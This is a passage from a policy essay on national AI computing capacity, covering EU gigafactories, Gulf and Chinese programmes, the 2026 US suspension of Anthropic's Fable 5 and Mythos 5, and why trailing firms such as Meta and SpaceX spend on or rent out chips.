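Some bidders are preparing anyway. Portugal has guaranteed its bid a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate is enough for 100,000 chips. The Czech bidder is already building a data centre near Prague and says it will operate even if the bid fails. If the winning bidders would have built without the programme's help, the programme will add less capacity than its chip count suggests.

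Others have started to doubt the business model. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports complaints from unnamed industry sources that very few European companies want to rent capacity to train their own models. The tender requires an even split between training and running models, but the sources estimate that demand is about 30% training and 70% running models. The sources would benefit from easier terms, but their complaint is specific enough to take seriously. An even split would also leave a 100,000-chip site with only 50,000 chips for training.

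### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have much bigger plans than any European government, and they rely more openly on American partners. The UAE has agreed a framework with the United States for a 5,000-megawatt AI campus. At full size, the campus could power 2.8 million to 3.8 million current chips, five to seven times as many as Colossus 2 has. HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, is aiming for 2,200 megawatts, enough for two to three sites the size of Colossus 2.

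Both figures are targets and shouldn't be counted as working capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but that total includes investments abroad. HUMAIN's figure of over $100 billion is planned spending, and they list the risk that HUMAIN fails to deliver among its main weaknesses.

A campus like the Emirati one mainly gives foreign developers somewhere to put their chips. The host country gets investment and a closer relationship with the companies at the frontier. Both Gulf states also develop their own models, including the UAE's open-weight Falcon family and Arabic-language models from HUMAIN. These projects are much smaller than the campuses.

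In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The chips, and much of the expertise needed to run them, still come from the United States. American policy on chip exports has also changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped chip imports for most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main requirements took effect. A later administration could introduce a similar rule, possibly while the Gulf sites are still under construction.

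### China

China has plenty of state money for computing, but its government can't freely buy the best chips. In February 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which shifts data centres towards western provinces with plentiful electricity. That October the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It later extended the controls to other countries that might pass chips on to China.

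A state-owned data centre faces the same restrictions as a private one. China's obvious alternative is to make its own chips, and in 2024 the government created a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But the controls on manufacturing equipment make domestic production much slower. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to still provide two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, after five years of controls.

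Even so, China has far more capacity than any other country behind the frontier. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. If the American share is still almost three-quarters, as it was in May 2025, China has about 15 per cent and all other countries together have about 10 per cent, though the 90 per cent and three-quarters figures may not be comparable.

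Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. If the American rental rules of November 2026 end this, state-backed data centres in China will matter more, and so will the shortage of chips to fill them.

Of these four cases, only China has domestic developers that already train models within months of the frontier. The state's contribution is hard to separate from that of private companies, because ByteDance, Alibaba and others themselves buy or rent much of the computing capacity used for the best Chinese models.

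### Other countries

Most other governments have chosen something smaller or more specialised. Japan is investing in particular domestic models and machines as a fallback, while remaining part of global supply chains. India puts more effort into using AI than into matching the frontier. It supports Sarvam, a company whose models work in Indian languages and serve health care and education.

| Country | Position | As of |
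|---|---|---|
| Canada | Government has committed a multibillion-dollar sum to public compute | July 2025 |
| India | National-language models and a supercomputer financed by the UAE; depends on foreign capital and chips | Mid-2026 |
| Japan | With the UAE, accounts for over two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment; depends on global supply chains | Mid-2026 |
| South Korea | No publicly known major concentration of AI chips in operation | 2026 |
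| Australia | No publicly known major concentration in operation; plans for sites on the scale of 1,000 megawatts | 2026 |

Japan accounts for a large share of disclosed investment, but money is a poor measure of computing capacity. The figures can include company stakes, research grants and overseas projects as well as chips, and governments differ in how much they disclose.

### Size and ownership compared

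The table below converts the main programmes to chips, using Woodward and Rogoyski's power estimates where governments or companies have announced only a figure in megawatts. The conversions are rough. Future chips will probably draw more power each, so a site planned for 2030 may hold fewer of them and still perform more computation.

| Programme | Who owns or controls it | Chips | Compared with Colossus 2 | Status in late 2026 |
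|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | Public | 5,400 | 1% | Operating |
| AIRR expansion, UK | Public, with some rented cloud capacity | 108,000 of Isambard's type | 20% | Planned for 2030 |
| Nebius in the UK | Private | 36,000–50,000 | 7–9% | Pledged for 2027 |
| Four smaller EU gigafactories, first phase | Private consortia, with governments buying time | 100,000 | 18% | Bids due February 2027 |
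| All seven EU gigafactories, full size | Private consortia, with governments buying time | 600,000 | 109% | Mostly unfunded |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | State-backed company | 1.2–1.7 million | 2–3 times | Target |
| UAE campus | Emirati and American partners | 2.8–3.8 million | 5–7 times | Framework agreed |

Only one national machine in the table is already operating, and it is the smallest. The plans that would exceed Colossus 2 all depend on private or foreign partners, and none is close to full size. For the next few years, most governments behind the frontier will therefore have enough public computing capacity to do research and run models, but not to train frontier models.

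Foreign companies control most of the existing capacity. An Oxford University study cited by TechRadar found specialised AI data centres in just 32 countries, with American and Chinese firms operating more than 90 per cent of them. CNAS found that about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American.

Public ownership doesn't remove the dependence either. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, and Zenith uses AMD's. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help gigafactory bidders get hardware. All three companies are American. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in the EU as in the US.

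Dependence on foreign models can have more immediate effects. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, including customers who reached them through the big cloud companies. It restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July. A government with its own data centre would still have lost Anthropic's models, but it could have kept an open-weight model running on chips it already had.

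## Should a country behind the frontier pay for frontier-scale computing?

A government that wants protection against another cut-off has roughly four options. It can train a frontier model, almost certainly with partners; back a developer some months behind the leaders; build enough capacity to run models others have trained; or buy access from the leaders and bargain for better terms. The right choice depends on how much better the newest systems are than slightly older ones, and on how reliably foreign suppliers will sell the newest ones. For the biggest projects, it also depends on whether a group of countries would stay together long enough to finish.

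The table shows what would have to be true for each option to be right. The cost of training comes from *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay by a fellow of the Carnegie Endowment, and the cost of running models comes from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Option | Right if | Rough public cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Slightly older systems are no substitute, foreign suppliers are unreliable, and partners stay for years | $500 billion over four years |
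| Follow at a distance | Older systems are good enough, leaders remain visible enough to copy, and other countries' open-weight models might dry up | From modest subsidies to nearly the cost of the frontier |
| Build capacity to run models | Older systems are good enough in an emergency, and open-weight models remain available | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Buy access and bargain | The newest systems matter, and suppliers will keep their contracts | Small if foreign companies pay for the data centres |

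On present evidence, no country outside the United States and China should pay for frontier-scale computing on its own. A reserve of computing capacity for running models is much easier to justify and costs less than a thousandth as much as Leicht's project.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a much smaller group of customers. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

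Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreign people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) relays a CNN report that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. There may have been a second cause. In an interview with Leicht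 on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Tom Reed cited a Wired report that officials objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company they alleged had ties to China.

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations allow the department to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

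The letter stretched both. It treated the use of a running model as an export, although the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested otherwise. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it lacked that power. The requirement also covered foreigners everywhere, including allies. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

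The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates this decision to 30 June, but the letter is dated 26 June. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with tighter safeguards.

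Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration approved. These arrangements probably matter more to foreign buyers than the 18 days do, because they give American officials a say in who gets a new model even when no order is in force.

Allied politicians mostly concluded that Washington could switch off AI systems their countries relied on. A British MP complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The G7 leaders met in France a few days later, and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six non-US leaders were "quite annoyed and upset". A European Commission spokesperson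 accepted the need for security measures but objected to discrimination against trusted partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

The episode is weaker evidence of hostility towards allies than these reactions suggest. Americans lost Fable 5 too, and Leicht thinks the effect on other countries was a side effect of domestic cybersecurity policy. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer that could switch back to Opus 4.8 lost only the newest version. But a supplier that cuts off its allies without thinking about them is still unreliable, and Americans were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

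### What $10 billion buys

The EU hopes to put close to $10 billion of public money into its gigafactories. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, so $10 billion buys about 250 megawatts. At their ratio of chips to power, that is enough for 140,000 to 190,000 chips, or 25 to 35 per cent of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

Leicht estimates higher costs, at $275 billion to $300 billion for 3 million chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power capacity, because a newcomer would have to pay a premium for construction expertise and compete for scarce chips. At those prices, $10 billion buys 170 to 220 megawatts and 100,000 to 110,000 chips, about a fifth of Colossus 2. Leicht warns that his numbers may be off by a lot, and Woodward and Rogoyski took theirs partly from a consultancy. Neither estimate includes years of electricity and staff costs.

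The hardware also wears out and goes out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski call its depreciation steep but don't give a rate. If, for illustration, computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost and lasts five years, the owner loses about $1.3 billion of value a year and must then spend almost $7 billion to replace it.

The site's rank would probably fall faster than its book value. If SpaceXAI expands Colossus 2 to a million chips, as it intends, the $10 billion site would fall to between 10 and 19 per cent of its size. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If that continued, a site just large enough for a frontier training run when it opened would have less than a quarter of the necessary capacity a year later, and a twentieth after two years. Woodward and Rogoyski point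 out that growth may now be slowing. The owner could also train better models on the same chips each year as methods improved, but the leaders' methods would improve too.

Renting doesn't avoid the expense. Leicht says Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus cluster, so $10 billion would cover eight months.

A country could run many AI services on a $10 billion site, but the site would be too small to compete at the frontier, even if the government repeated the purchase every few years. Brookings seems right to argue that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars are unlikely to change the strategic balance.

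### The $500 billion coalition

Leicht's case for spending far more rests on two premises: the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and no ally can count on American supply. If both are true, a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one. He dismisses anything short of a full-scale attempt as "sovereignty theatre".

Leicht proposes a company that governments would own and researchers would run much like an existing frontier developer. The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could also join. The company would absorb teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere and, with luck, deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version of joint development seven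 months before the suspension, to which Leicht adds an itemised list of costs.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Political support at home, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Taking over or renting capacity until the new sites open | $25 billion |
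| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Data centres account for just under 60% of the total, so a government that budgeted only for computing capacity would leave out about $200 billion of other costs. Staff costs are high partly because the project couldn't offer shares in a company about to go public, so it would have to match American pay in cash and compensate recruits for the equity they gave up.

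The total comes to about $125 billion a year. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 and concludes that no group of middle powers could match that spending. Leicht replies that the project wouldn't need to, because it wouldn't have billions of customers to serve and could manage with roughly what one American developer has planned. That is plausible for the first few years, but he also expects the first frontier model to be useful for only about three months. After that, the project would need a large business or more public money to pay for the next one.

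The coalition looks like the weakest part of the plan. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since all three depend on American security guarantees. The United States could offer any member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. It could also stop the sale of chips, nearly all of which would come from one American company. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money in advance and forfeit it if they leave. The coalition would counter a chip embargo by threatening to withhold things American developers need, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips. He calls this a highly risky bet.

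Europe's recent record doesn't help his case. A third of EU governments have promised nothing to the gigafactories, a far smaller project. Days before the suspension, the European Commission proposed a technology package covering chips, cloud services, AI and open-source software, with a target of €422 billion over ten years. Nolan reported that the Commission hadn't confirmed where the money would come from. The suspension may have changed some minds, but Bertuzzi found European governments still far from agreeing on how much to spend.

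Leicht doesn't expect his plan to happen either. He invites sceptics to read the essay as showing that frontier sovereignty is unaffordable, and he told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay for its share. He still thinks access deals with American companies are the best approach for now. His estimate is therefore most useful as a test for ministers who say they want AI sovereignty. If they mean a frontier model, they would have to spend roughly the amount he estimates, and spending a tenth as much would give them less than a tenth of the independence.

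The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, also answers no, for more practical reasons. Britain has about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, industrial electricity costs four times as much as in America, and a grid connection can take a decade. The institute therefore wants the country to concentrate on using AI in health, education, defence and other sectors, which would still require more data centres than it has. The paper was published in July 2025, before anyone had tested what happens when the models a country relies on suddenly become unavailable. That weakens the case for concentrating on deployment, but Britain's limits on land, power and money remain. Leicht agrees that no single country could fund a frontier project, so the two don't disagree about what Britain should do alone.

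### Is a follower worth paying for?

The cheaper option is a national or regional developer that stays some months behind the frontier. Leicht rejects this as a route to sovereignty. If the US government withholds the best systems, he argues, a follower can't study them well enough to copy them, and having the second-best system doesn't make up for lacking the best. If the US government allows their sale, he adds, importing them costs much less than building an inferior version.

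But June 2026 fits neither case, because the supplier sold its models, stopped for 18 days and then resumed sales. A slightly older model is useful during such an interruption if it is already running. The better objection to training such a model is that a country can download one for free. Training its own makes sense mainly as insurance in case other countries stop publishing theirs.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends heavily on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. In a separate set of 41 hacking tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best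 closed models averaged about 20.

That is a large gap for a security agency trying to find flaws before an attacker does. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer loses, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and a buyer of Fable 5 gets answers to cybersecurity questions from Opus 4.8 anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski also think much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first, doesn't need a frontier model. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. It probably wouldn't for a hospital or a tax office. But in offensive and defensive hacking, one model can fail every time where another succeeds half the time, even if their scores on general tests differ only slightly.

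A developer behind the frontier can spend less by copying the leaders than by working independently. In the interview, Leicht said an independent follower would need almost as much money and talent as a leader and still arrive four months late. He sees some value in followers because they can weaken American companies' bargaining power and let domestic firms train models on data they don't want to share. He would therefore encourage them through ordinary economic policy, without a giant public project. That seems a sensible limit on the spending.

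### Enough capacity to keep working

Running an existing model costs far less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a government tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars to equip itself to run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive public services and critical infrastructure. Adapting a model to a national language or a particular field costs single-digit millions more. A team able to test models independently and train people to operate them would cost tens of millions a year.

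At Leicht's price of nearly $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, $100 million would buy a little over 1,000 chips. That is enough to run about 16 copies of Kimi K3, if each copy uses 64 chips. These could serve many users at once, but not a whole economy, so ministers would have to decide beforehand which hospitals, agencies and utilities got priority.

A country can take this option without a coalition, and an American order can't switch off a model it has already downloaded. The main weakness is quality. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the option as a floor that doesn't give parity with countries at the frontier. New open-weight models could also become harder to get. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future releases. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia and others publicly opposed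 such limits. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawful copies of the parameters and the chips to run them, rather than rely on a website staying open.

Even if the reserve is small, some of the money should probably go toward testing how users would switch between models. A hospital that has built its software around one company's model may take weeks to move to another, which would be too slow for an interruption of 18 days.

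### Hosting in return for access

Countries that want the newest models but can't afford to train them have to buy them. Leicht thinks they can improve the terms by offering space for data centres. American developers don't have enough capacity to serve their customers. A country could help one of them build a large site quickly in return for a written guarantee that any model on general sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. He thinks an offer of about a gigawatt within one to two years might be enough.

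The developer or its cloud partner would pay for most of the construction, and the host country would supply land, power and faster permits. The developer's interests would be the host's main protection. For example, a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips in Australia would have good reason to lobby Washington for an Australian exemption.

No country has clearly obtained such a guarantee. Leicht sees the beginnings of one in Norway, where OpenAI has partly withdrawn and Microsoft has taken over the project. He thinks the United Arab Emirates was in no position to ask for one, because it was already hard to persuade Washington to allow the chip exports. He thinks countries should negotiate with companies rather than the US government, partly because of Britain's experience. After Britain and the US signed a technology deal, American negotiators brought food safety standards into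 the talks, and OpenAI backed away from its British data centre plans, citing energy prices and copyright.

Reed put to Leicht the objection that developers are powerless if the US government intervenes. Leicht replied that the Fable 5 suspension wouldn't have breached a guarantee of equal access, since Americans had lost the model too. That is true of Fable 5, but from 26 June approved American organisations had Mythos 5 and almost everyone abroad did not. A guarantee for models on general sale wouldn't have covered Mythos 5. Leicht accepts that access to restricted models would require shared security standards, including scrutiny of a country's ties to China, and that hosting would help only a little. The guarantee is therefore least useful for restricted models, where the lead over older models matters most.

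Hosting may also make dependence more formal. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the CNAS finding that countries which build data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly end up relying on another part of the American technology industry. A host might accept conditions like the Emirates' limits on cooperation with China and still get only a contract that an is-informed letter could override. The objection is fair, but most of these countries already depend on American models and get nothing in exchange. A host could also insist on the right to use part of the site for its own open-weight models during a cut-off, which would give it a reserve at much lower public cost.

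Countries with something scarcer than land have more to bargain with. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, proposes that middle powers first form a coalition to pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and use it to negotiate access to frontier models. guywj admits that such leverage has shown clear limits in practice, with ASML as the main example. But the coalition would need little money at the start, and seeing whether it held together under American pressure would give members better evidence of whether their partners would stay before they decided whether to spend $500 billion on Leicht's project.

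## Why do trailing companies spend on computing capacity, and when do they stop?

A company behind the frontier has much the same options as a government, but must earn its money back. It can spend enough to overtake the leaders, sell a slightly worse model for less, release its model's parameters, or rent its chips to the leaders. Meta has done the first three within a year. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, now makes more than half its money from renting chips to the leaders, as Udinmwen reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

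### What the best model is worth to a customer

The first two options depend on how much more customers will pay for the best model. Suppose a finished task is worth V to a customer, and a failed attempt costs F in time spent noticing and redoing it. A model succeeds with probability p and costs c per attempt. The leader's model (1) is a better buy than the follower's (2) when

(p₁ − p₂) × (V + F) > c₁ − c₂

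Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that in July one task in its tests cost $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $0.94 on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored three points lower on its index. Index points don't translate directly into success rates, but if three points meant three more successes in every hundred tasks, the extra $1.81 would be worth paying whenever V + F was above about $60. V + F is well above that for reviewing a contract and below it for sorting an email.

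A company that spends to overtake is betting that most of the money is in the expensive tasks. So far that bet looks reasonable. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. 80,000 Hours says China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, with models about six months behind. But most of the Chinese companies give their best models away, so the difference in revenue isn't a reliable measure of what a six-month lead is worth.

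Trailing companies have difficulty competing on price because the leaders also sell cheaper models. In the July tests, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 a task, less than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26 or xAI's Grok 4.5 at $0.31. By August, Luna had competition too, from an Alibaba model with only 27 billion parameters that had matched its score (Willison, 2026).

A follower can still win on price for a while. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares Ember, Meta's November model, with Claude Haiku 5.5. The two have the same score, but Ember costs $0.14 a task and Haiku costs $0.41. Both have the same price per token, so Ember presumably uses fewer tokens. Meta's much larger Muse Wonder scores 8 points more and costs $6.95 a task. By the same rough rule as before, Wonder is worth the extra money only for tasks where V + F is above about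 $85.

Releasing a model's parameters earns nothing directly, since anyone with enough chips can run the model and undercut its developer. The developer has to make money from something else, such as hosting, consulting or advertising, and may also hope to keep its rivals from charging much. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay alongside them arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that America needs open models to compete with Chinese ones.

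Meta is less open with its larger models. Muse Spark, from April, was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, and Muse Wonder is closed too. Meta now gives away the models it could charge least for, whereas it published its earlier Llama models even when they were close to the best available.

### Meta's spending

Meta's capital spending has roughly doubled each year. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) puts planned spending for 2026 at $145 billion, up 101 per cent from an implied total of about $72 billion in 2025. Third-quarter figures from Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race* and Meta's own results extend the comparison back to 2024.

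| July to September | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Under $10 billion | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Revenue | About $41 billion | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Spending as a share of revenue | Under 25% | 38% | 54% |

In October 2026, Meta (2026) narrowed its capital spending forecast for the year to between $135 billion and $145 billion. Its free cash flow for the quarter, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion. It still had $82 billion in cash and securities, so it could keep spending at this rate for years if its advertising revenue held steady.

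Meta gives two reasons for spending so much. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, said that AI already brings in substantial extra advertising revenue, because users stay longer and see better recommendations, and that the company's Superintelligence Labs will create new sources of revenue later (reported in Spanish in ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses*, 2026). Zuckerberg had made a similar case a year earlier, saying that he wanted capacity in place before "superintelligence" arrived and that, if it came late, the existing business could profitably use far more compute than it was getting.

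That fallback makes the gamble much safer for Meta than for a company that sells only models. But it is a better reason to buy chips than to chase the frontier, because the recommendation systems that Zuckerberg credited with a 5 per cent rise in time spent on Facebook don't need the world's best language model. A Scotiabank analyst quoted in Mint thought Meta would need "a bevy of new revenue streams" to justify the spending.

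Meta is trying to recover some of its spending by selling subscriptions to Muse, its personal assistant, for $20 or $100 a month. Assuming that everything Meta buys in 2026 lasts five years on average, that year's purchases cost $29 billion for each year of use. Meta would need about 120 million people paying $20 a month to cover this. That would be a huge number of subscribers for any other company, but it is about 3 per cent of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps every day. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Kantrowitz in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance* (2026) that a top model alone doesn't win, and that Meta's advantage is having the products and distribution as well.

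### Did Meta reach the frontier?

Meta had plenty of chips and researchers in 2025, but Llama 4 still failed. Bosworth says the company had unknowingly put all its ideas for later models into Llama 3 and had none left for Llama 4. Meta fell behind on reasoning and on mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of a model is used for each token. As late as July 2026, it was renting models from its competitors.

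Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, fourteen months after it began rebuilding its AI work in mid-2025, according to its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who runs the new labs, said Wonder took about ten times as much training compute as Muse Spark. Zuckerberg credited both the compute and long, careful scientific work, in an interview in The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). Nobody outside Meta can separate the effects of the two, but Llama 4 suggests that chips alone weren't enough.

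Forlini cites Meta's own test results and two independent testers as evidence that the company has caught up. Artificial Analysis called the models a material jump over Meta's earlier ones, and Vals ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models* lists the launch scores on Artificial Analysis's general index.

| Model | Developer | Score, October 2026 |
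|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 52 |

Llama 4 had scored 10 on the same index, according to CzechCrunch's *Zuckerberg ukázal AI, která má dostat Metu na vrchol*. On these numbers Zuckerberg's claim is fair. Meta had the second-best model in the table, ahead of the best from OpenAI and Google, and by the usual definition it was no longer a trailing developer. It hadn't overtaken Anthropic. (Meta's own "Personal Superintelligence Index" does put Wonder Full first, but a company's own index shouldn't count for much.)

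Meta's commercial position is weaker than the scores suggest. Developers who pay by the token can buy only the ordinary Wonder, and CzechCrunch found that it costs the same as Opus 5.5, which scores six points more. Wang had promised a price significantly below the competition. Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Meta's programming tool. Meta may not have the capacity to offer it more widely, or it may want programmers to sign up for the tool.

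In June, Leicht pointed to Meta's internal troubles and xAI's rental business as signs that companies close to the frontier saw no business case for being second-best. By October, he had been proved wrong about Meta's prospects, but he may have been right about the business case, since Meta responded to being behind by spending twice as much to catch up.

### Followers that can't afford the chase

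Few other trailing companies could copy Meta, which spent more than $25 billion on capital projects in one quarter. Leicht thinks $25 billion would buy the worthwhile half of the AI companies in Europe, Canada and other middle powers.

Mistral is one of those companies, and it apparently trains on far less compute than xAI. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the latest version of the Artificial Analysis index, according to Raschka. On that version, which is harder than the one in the table above, Muse Wonder scores 44 and the cheap Muse Ember scores 36. A customer who cares only about quality and price has little reason to choose Mistral. Its best prospects are probably customers who will accept weaker performance to get a European supplier or a model they can run on their own machines. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June must have made those advantages easier to sell.

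Chinese developers have better models than Mistral but are also short of money and chips. Releasing models openly suits them partly because users supply the hardware. A company that can't serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres can still get its model widely used, though it collects little of the revenue. The largest Chinese companies rent extra capacity abroad, in the same market where SpaceX leases out capacity. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

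### SpaceX becomes a landlord

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, xAI's first giant data centre, with more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* (Tom's Hardware) suggests a technical reason for the deal. The site contains several generations of Nvidia chips, which slows large training runs because the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. The mix matters much less for serving customers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres.

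There were commercial reasons too. In The Decoder's view, Grok, xAI's own model, didn't have enough users to justify the site. SpaceX was about to go public and wanted a large, dependable customer. In the blog post *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) seems right to think that financial engineering, a real shortage of compute and SpaceX's skill at building data centres all played a part.

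SpaceX could hardly expect to earn as much by using its chips for Grok as it can by renting them out. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month, initially for six months. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, for about 110,000 chips, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), which relays Reuters. At Leicht's price of nearly $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, that many chips would cost about $11 billion. Google's payments would cover that in about a year, or slightly longer once electricity and staff are included.

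xAI hasn't dropped out of the race. It kept its newer site, Colossus 2, to train the next Grok, and in July Grok 4.5 scored 76 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, against 80 for the leader. But the research side looked thin. Huxiu reported that by mid-May eight co-founders had left, and that the team responsible for the first phase of training had shrunk from more than twenty people to fewer than five. In November Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, warned his engineers that renting out the chips might be more profitable than developing new AI, and that wasting them was a firing offence.

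Musk's warning is close to a rule for when a trailing company should stop. The money for Colossus 1 is already spent, so the relevant cost of using it for Grok is the $1.25 billion a month in rent that SpaceX would give up. A company should keep trying to catch up only if it expects to earn more in the long run from using its chips than from renting them out. As the leaders become more successful, they can pay more for chips, which makes it more expensive for a trailing company to keep its own. Meta is less exposed to this pressure as long as its advertising business can use spare chips profitably.

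### Where the chips go when a follower gives up

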